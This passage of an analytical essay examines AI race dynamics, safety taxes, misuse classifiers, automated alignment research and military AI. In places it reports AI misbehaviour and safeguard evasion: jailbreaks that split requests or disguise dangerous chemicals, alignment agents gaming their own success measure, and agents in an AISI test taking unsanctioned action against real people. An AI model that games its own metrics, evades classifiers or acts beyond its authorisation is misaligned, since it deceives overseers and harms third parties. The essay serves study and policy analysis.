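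Safety research can also advance steadily, as it does in the model by Fudenberg and Koh. In the example given earlier, the two firms could sustain restraint only if racing carried a hazard of at least 2 percent a year. Better protection against the dangers of moving too fast may therefore encourage racing. If the hazard is constant at 3 percent, an advance that halves it to 1.5 percent makes a failure less likely but rules out lasting restraint, within the main class of strategies studied. Research that raises the speed at which a firm can safely move makes restraint easier to sustain. Speeding up safety research from half to three quarters of full speed lowers the required hazard from 2 to 1 percent, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth.

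### The price of compute and the safety tax

Cheaper compute poses a similar choice, since a developer can spend it on safety or on performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide the compute they buy between the two. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, then

performance = B × Xₚ^β,
safety = A × Xₛ^α ÷ performance^θ.

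Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means 9-to-1 odds, or a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one of the same kind. If customers buy only safe systems, as they might with self-driving cars, θ can be close to zero or negative.

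Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, safety falls by 29 percent, and a developer's chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90 percent to 86 percent. If θ is instead 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent, and the chance rises from 90 percent to 91 percent. With identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it. They cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, which is weak evidence of what θ would be for much stronger systems.

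A subsidy for one developer can increase or reduce safety, depending on its size. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can be careful without losing. This assumes that the prize is fixed and that performance has no value beyond winning it. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety by leaving rivals just far enough behind that they cut corners.

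Subsidising the most careful developer is not always the best way to make AI safer. When two developers differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is better in many settings of the model to subsidise the less worried one. The less worried developer cuts safety sharply to keep up with a subsidised rival, while the more careful developer cuts safety less in the same position. Subsidising the more careful developer works more reliably when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

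Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not a promising policy and favors subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. But an audit covers only how carefully a company works, not how fast. Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. Gan finds that such an agreement can lower risk through extra safety effort but does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from moving faster. In the example at the start, a rule that held the company to 5 units would have preserved the whole benefit of the safety advance.

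### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Nobody has measured risk compensation in frontier AI. The best evidence comes from driving, where the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that Americans had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Later work on seat belts found a much smaller effect, if any. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt use and traffic deaths across the United States. They found that belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. FORRT's entry on the paper in a database of replications records a successful reassessment in 2023, which linked the stricter type of belt law to a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among people in cars.

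The evidence on driver-assistance systems is more mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched a year of Israeli speeding tickets to 2.6 million cars. It examined systems that warn drivers when they drift out of a lane, get too close to the car in front, or approach a pedestrian. The estimates imply roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets for car models with these systems. After the study adjusted for drivers' tendency to break other traffic rules, measured by parking tickets, the association remained only among models whose drivers were prone to violations. The data cover car models, not individual drivers, so they can't show that the warnings caused anyone to speed.

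The offset is larger when people compete. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, the same research found that drivers crashed more often but were less likely to be injured. In Formula One, the offset may have been complete. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

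AI laboratories are more like racing drivers, who may win a race by speeding, than ordinary drivers, who save only a few minutes. This comparison suggests that extra risk-taking would offset a substantial part of the benefit of safer technology, but usually not all of it. However, a racing driver suffers much of the harm from a crash and so has good reason to be careful, whereas a laboratory would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster and so may already be taking most of the risks it wants to take. If so, a safety advance would lead to less extra risk-taking, but only because the laboratory was already taking too much risk.

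In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. This also gives some reason to doubt that safer technology would lead to much more risk-taking, since people who pay so little attention to a higher risk may not respond much to a lower one either. But the players were members of the public in a short online game, and a laboratory or defence ministry can employ people to study such risks for years.

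### More reliable weapons

Armed forces leave some technologies unused because they don't trust them. Stafford and colleagues observed in 2022 that the major military powers had chosen not to field fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared the weapons would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. Some experts and officials expect such weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. The danger may be greatest before then, when a partial improvement persuades a government that a weapon is safe enough to use even though serious risks remain.

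President Eisenhower secretly authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not delay them. He knew this increased the chance of an unintended nuclear war. A government willing to accept that risk so that human officers could act faster might also accept it with software once the software seemed dependable. Stafford and colleagues cite a 2019 article that urged the United States to consider a fully automated system for detecting a nuclear attack and launching a counterstrike. They worry that ideas for making such systems more reliable could lead countries to take greater risks overall.

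Better reliability also doesn't reduce the dangers that come from a weapon working well. Suppose one country builds an AI system that can find another's nuclear missiles. More testing would reduce the risk that the system might mistakenly report an attack. But if the system works perfectly, the other country may fear losing its missiles in a first strike, and more testing gives it better reason to. In a crisis, it may decide to launch its missiles while it still can.

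But better testing also prevents accidents. Stafford and colleagues cite an estimate that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War. The military was going to fly the new aircraft even if they were unsafe, so safer designs and more training would have saved lives with little extra risk-taking to offset them. Much of today's military AI may be in the same position. Hegseth's open acceptance of "imperfect alignment" suggests that fear of malfunction no longer limits ordinary uses such as logistics or intelligence analysis. For those uses, more reliable AI should mostly mean fewer accidents. But distrust of the machine is one of the main reasons governments still hold back from using weapons that choose their own targets or systems that could launch nuclear missiles, so a modest gain in reliability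 there could increase the danger.

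## Whether safety research also raises capability

In the race models, a developer has no reason to skip a precaution that maintains or improves performance, and some safety research produces such precautions. But if a safer model is also a better product, the research that made it safer has also advanced the race. How much safety and capability research overlap is partly an empirical question, and researchers have now measured several parts of it.

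### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's alignment team applied to language models to make them do what people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. When asked for a short story about a frog, GPT-3 might respond with more requests for stories.

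About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

The main measurement was how often contractors preferred one model's responses to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain was in safety. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But the training did little to prevent misuse. When a prompt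 asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions.

The method's training steps used about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute for the largest model, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of completing sentences sensibly, and translation from French, a loss in performance that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step recovered most of the loss. The model then beat GPT-3 at completing sentences but still trailed on the other three tests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the tax to be low because a high one would give people a reason to use unaligned models.

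By that standard the method succeeded, which is awkward for anyone worried about a race. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than a larger model. OpenAI was already selling access to these models, and it trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way. Reinforcement learning after the initial training has since become a major source of capability. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes the company's newest model as its predecessor with far more of this training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of that training probably rewards completed work rather than human approval, so safety researchers can't take all the credit or blame. Customers also wanted models that followed instructions, and a company would probably have found a way to provide them soon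 anyway. The alignment team may have brought the product forward by a year or two, or by much less.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety test mostly measures general ability, a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a stronger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for tests of this sort. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, among other things. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is then

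w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout the table.

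| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

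More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge tend to follow capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. For example, on the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation was −37.3 percent for the version with ambiguous questions and 76.8 percent for the version that supplies the missing facts. Google DeepMind had reported results on the second version as a measure of safety.

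The study shows that stronger models get better results on some safety tests. It does not show that work on those tests makes models stronger, although a team rewarded for a higher TruthfulQA score will often find that improving the whole model is the easiest way to get one. The results are also dated, since the models in the study, which included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than those of 2026. Sycophancy, for example, may no longer get worse as models improve. Later work has mostly measured how much a particular safeguard reduces performance or adds to expenses, which is more useful to a developer in a race.

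### What safeguards cost

In October 2026, Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of how security training affects a model's hacking ability. This ability had risen steadily while Kimi K3.1 Pro was being trained, although nobody had intended it to. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Given three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the uncut version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version on 81 percent.

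The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the released version kept about five sixths of the improvement. It also kept most or all of its general coding ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

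Here the safety measure is to give up a capability that armed forces and intelligence agencies want. Moonshot could do this partly because of the limit it chose. Moonshot says that a model whose weights anyone can download should not advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A company that follows this rule can release more dangerous models whenever its closed rivals do. The rule restrains a company that trails the leaders, but the leaders still set the pace. It also does not restrain other trailing companies. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks.

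Misuse classifiers screen conversations and block those in which the user seems to want help with, for example, a chemical weapon. Running them takes extra compute, though the amount has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run a model and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests. It cut the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent.

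Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the system more robust by having a classifier read each response together with the request. This caught more attacks that hid a request in harmless-looking fragments or had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, but it used 50 percent more compute than the old system. The team then cut compute use by a factor of about 40 by adding a probe, which reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The probe screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1 percent of compute and its refusal rate at 0.05 percent. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every test question.

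The probe grew out of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Here, safety research reduced the resources needed for safety without giving the model new abilities. In the race models, such reductions generally lead to more safety, so a reduction of this size matters. It may also make a company willing to release a stronger model, which is the risk compensation described earlier.

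Another company has since achieved similarly low overhead when monitoring for hacking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that slowed a Reflection AI model's output by only 0.6 percent. In a test, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text. The 0.6 percent excludes the additional chip the probe needs, which would add an eighth to the hardware if the model ran on eight chips. By contrast, OpenAI acknowledges that it now uses significant compute to look for signs of misalignment in every session where GPT-6 Astra uses tools, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised AI chip.

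When a classifier blocks legitimate work, a customer can lose much more than the compute used to run it. Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results showing that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to hacking. That drop is several times the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on the version of the benchmark that Moonshot used, so it is large enough to change which company appears to be ahead.

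Companies can reduce this tax by making safeguards more accurate or by relaxing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The stated aim was to stop blocking harmless requests. The drop could come from more accurate safeguards or from looser ones, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

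### AI that does safety research

All these safeguards required human researchers, but some people think AI will soon do most of this work. That prospect is the strongest reason for saying that capability must come before safety. Amodei argued that models in 2023 were too weak to show the faults worth studying. If models can also do the studying, each advance in capability also makes them better at safety research.

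In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 with agents built on Anthropic's Claude. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, used them to train small open models, checked the scores and tried again. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

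The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, these methods did not degrade capabilities, still worked on safety tests the agents had not seen, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while experienced human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because it sets their best ideas, reached through repeated testing, against the humans' average idea. Still, the result is good evidence that some faults can be corrected with little or no loss of capability. It also suggests that the link between sycophancy and capability in 2024 reflected how companies trained their models then, rather than a fixed law.

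Such work is also inexpensive. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours working on methods for training a model without correct answers. Their best method scored 0.97, where 1 means matching a model that had the correct answers. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

In both experiments, the agents could check their success against a benchmark. Much of safety research has no such score, so somebody has to judge which ideas deserve months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested that judgement by asking models which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human expert and 50 percent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10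 points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

One weakness of the test is that it treats experts' preferences as the truth, since nobody knows which proposals would have worked. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had done very little thinking and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores. Still, the gap between the best model and the experts gives some reason to doubt that models will automatically gain good judgement about safety as their general capability increases.

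Poor judgement could do worse than waste time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Humans would have to estimate how safe the next model is from an enormous body of the agents' work, and errors that are hard to detect would carry through to that estimate. There are small-scale examples of the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which the agents gamed their own measure of success unnoticed.

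*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes a sequence that partly avoids this. Agents would first do experimental work that people can check, much of it on better ways to evaluate research and detect deception. Humans could then use these methods to judge work that is harder to check. The plan depends on models that can do the checkable work arriving long enough before dangerous ones.

Using AI agents to speed up safety research does not by itself ensure that the research finishes before dangerous capabilities arrive, because the same agents can improve capability. Designing training data to raise a benchmark score, for example, is as useful for programming as for honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with half the agents on each task, the next dangerous capability is 12 months away and the safety work for it will take 24. If agents become ten times as fast at both, the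 capability arrives after 1.2 months and the safety work still finishes later, after 2.4. Safety work also tends to be harder to score, so agents may speed it up less. If it speeds up only fivefold, it takes 4.8 months, which is four times as long as the capability takes instead of twice.

Moving agents to safety research helps. With two thirds of them on safety, both tasks in the original example take 18 months, and with more than two thirds, safety finishes first. The August experiment therefore supports a limited form of the claim that capability must come first. Claude had to be good enough at research before it could do this work. It now is, at least where success is measurable, so a company can use it for safety research without building anything stronger. Competition makes that choice harder, because a company that assigns agents to safety may fall behind a rival that uses its agents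 to advance capability.

### Choosing what to develop first

Human researchers and their funders also have to choose what to speed up. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its main example is low-emission energy, which let governments limit climate change without giving up electricity by bringing forward a cleaner way of producing it. For other risks, the paper suggests delaying technologies that increase the danger and advancing defences against them, safety features for them, and less dangerous substitutes.

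They judge a project by whether it improves relative timing. If a project brings a safeguard forward by a months and the danger it guards against forward by b months, it helps when a is greater than b. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 12 months and its safeguard in 24. A project with a = 6 and b = 2 moves them to 10 and 18 months, which shortens the unprotected period from 12 months to 8. The project passes the test, but the capability still arrives two months earlier, and a rival that sees it coming may speed up in response. Someone who worries mainly about the race should therefore look for projects where b is close to zero, even if a is smaller.

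Misuse classifiers meet that stricter standard fairly well, because filtering a model's conversations doesn't improve its abilities. Removing hacking data from training meets it better, because it delays the dangerous ability in the developer's own models. Training on human feedback is hard to judge even in hindsight, because it gave developers a practical way to shape a model's behaviour, which most later alignment work relies on, but also turned language models into a mass-market product.

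The main objection to the whole approach is that nobody can predict whether a result will help safety or capability. Ren and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They set out plausible arguments for and against each area of safety research, and found them a poor guide to which benchmarks would follow capability. Even two ways of scoring the same property could give opposite answers. For calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy and another only 20.1 percent.

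Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach requires foresight, and claim only that foresight is sometimes possible. That is enough to sort projects roughly. A funder can see, without forecasting every use of a result, that a method for making a model complete more tasks will probably help the race and that a method for detecting misuse probably won't. Some projects will be sorted wrongly. Interpretability, for instance, made classifiers cheaper, but a better understanding of models could also one day help companies build stronger models. Developers can correct some errors as Moonshot did, by training a model with and without a safety measure and publishing the difference. An early abstract of *Differential technology development* adds that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are easier to see.

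In a race, control over timing is harder to achieve than foresight. A laboratory that holds back a result because it would raise capability delays only itself, and perhaps not for long, as the speed with which DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 suggests. Advancing a safeguard is easier than delaying a danger because it doesn't require rivals to agree, though whether to share the safeguard with them is a separate decision. Governments and charities that fund research are in the best position to apply the test, because they lose no customers by paying for work with a low b. Companies in a race are likely to pay first for safety research that also improves their products.

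## What general capability gains do to the balance of power

The safety research described so far raised capability mostly as a side effect, but laboratories pursue much larger gains on purpose. These gains are general, so a model built to write better software is also better at breaking into a rival's networks. When a foreign company releases such a model, governments have to consider what a foreign army could do with it.

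### How fast the frontier is moving

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives a probability p to each piece of unseen text that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N,

so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this skill underlies most of what modern AI can do.

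METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures within days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a laboratory that is six months ahead has a loss 0.078 lower than its rival's. At the old rate, a gap of that size required a lead of about 42 months. A rival can therefore stay six months behind while the gap in what the two can build becomes seven times as wide.

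However, loss is not the same as power, and the sevenfold figure probably overstates the change. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Loss also barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), although models improved enormously in that time.

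The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of research gains at once. That would produce a sudden jump without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Measures of finished models show a smaller acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of earlier progress instead of 42. The lower figure better reflects the balance of power because armies and companies use finished models.

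### Why faster gains can make rivals escalate

More capable models make the race more dangerous partly because winning matters more. When AI could do little more than translate documents and recommend films, a country didn't lose much by coming second. A model that can run research programmes or plan military operations could change which country is stronger, which gives each side more reason to hurry.

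A lead that grows in value also gives the laggard a reason to act early. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. The laggard has a 50 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 to it. If its chance will soon fall to 20 percent, the best peaceful settlement it can later expect is 0.3, because the leader could get 0.7 by fighting. The laggard does better by fighting now, unless the leader makes up the difference at once. A promise to be generous later won't help, since nothing would force the leader to keep it. In general, the danger arises when

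fall in the laggard's chance of winning > combined cost of war to both sides.

If the laggard's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, it could expect up to 0.5 from a later settlement and would have no reason to attack. Faster AI progress makes large, sudden drops in that chance more likely.

Faster progress also leaves less time to react. Suppose an army needs 18 months to field a defence against a new kind of attack. If a new generation of models arrives every three years, the defence is ready before the next generation. If progress is seven times faster, a new generation arrives about every five months, and three arrive before the defence is ready. A government in that position may strike early, or let machines respond because its officers can't keep up.

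Finally, new capabilities create new ways to attack. A state that would never bomb a rival's data centre might still hack its network or sabotage its AI projects. These attacks are less risky than open war, so governments may be more willing to launch them and could set off a larger conflict by mistake.

### How large the leads are

How strong these pressures are depends on how far apart the rivals are, and estimates of that gap vary widely by measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. By March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap as "effectively closed". On the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' responses, Anthropic scored 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 percent of the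 time.

The gap is clearer on harder tasks. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. However, AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that closed models made later in 2026. A separate evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models. These results roughly agree with the three-to-eight-month range that AsiaOne collected.

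The American lead in compute is much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the site probably held. It put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 12 percent at the top of the range.

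Comparing two sites doesn't show the full gap between the two countries, since China could spread its chips across more places. But the gap in production is also wide. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A major cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

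Allowing chip exports to China could narrow this gap faster than Huawei's production can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

RAND argued, with good reason, that compute matters more than benchmark scores. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies is stronger. A search for software flaws that took the whole Inner Mongolian site 14 days would take Colossus 2 one day if the work divided cleanly. Rivals can also copy an idea in months, as DeepSeek did after o1, but they can't build a matching chip factory that quickly.

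None of these leads is obviously decisive. A decisive strategic advantage would have to let one state overcome every rival's defences, including nuclear weapons, before the others caught up. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares such an advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced crushed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. A six-month lead is small by that standard. It would equal three and a half years of progress at the earlier speed if progress ran seven times faster, and 20 years only if progress ran 40 times faster. People who expect a decisive advantage therefore usually expect recursive self-improvement to speed progress up much further.

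### Cyber operations

Of the military uses of AI, hacking has the best direct evidence of rapid gains. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weakness for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route in, and its designers had reviewed its security against likely threats.

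OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected it to hold out for much longer.

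Real attacks would be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. In its tests, which included some on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. The best-protected military systems would probably be as hard to attack as those "Elite" challenges.

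Still, more people can attempt an attack if it costs $168. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. The United States would then have had an advantage for a few months, after which anyone could use a similar model for attacks.

More hacking also means more chances for misunderstanding. Ben Buchanan pointed out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into each other's networks partly to learn what attacks are coming. The victim often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing to shut the network down, so it may assume the worst. With AI agents, it is also possible that no government ordered the intrusion. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.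 If a company's agents took such action against a rival country's power grid during a crisis, the rival might reasonably blame the company's government.

### Nuclear forces that can no longer hide

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an AI lead could be decisive. Under Fearon's condition, no shift in power is worth fighting over if the war would destroy both countries. But this holds only if a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack, and many would survive because they are hidden, on submarines at sea or on trucks that move around the countryside.

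Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making hidden nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy. AI could help by searching satellite images, radar and sonar records far faster than human analysts can. But if a country has 20 hidden missiles, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, that chance must be very high for the attacker to be likely to destroy them all.

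| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even 99 percent accuracy leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also can't fully test its system without starting the war. If it thinks the system is equally likely to destroy 99 percent or 50 percent of the missiles, its chance of complete success falls to 41 percent. For reasons like these, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will remove the threat of retaliation in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). Seawater still hides submarines well, and states can respond with decoys, jamming and more launchers.

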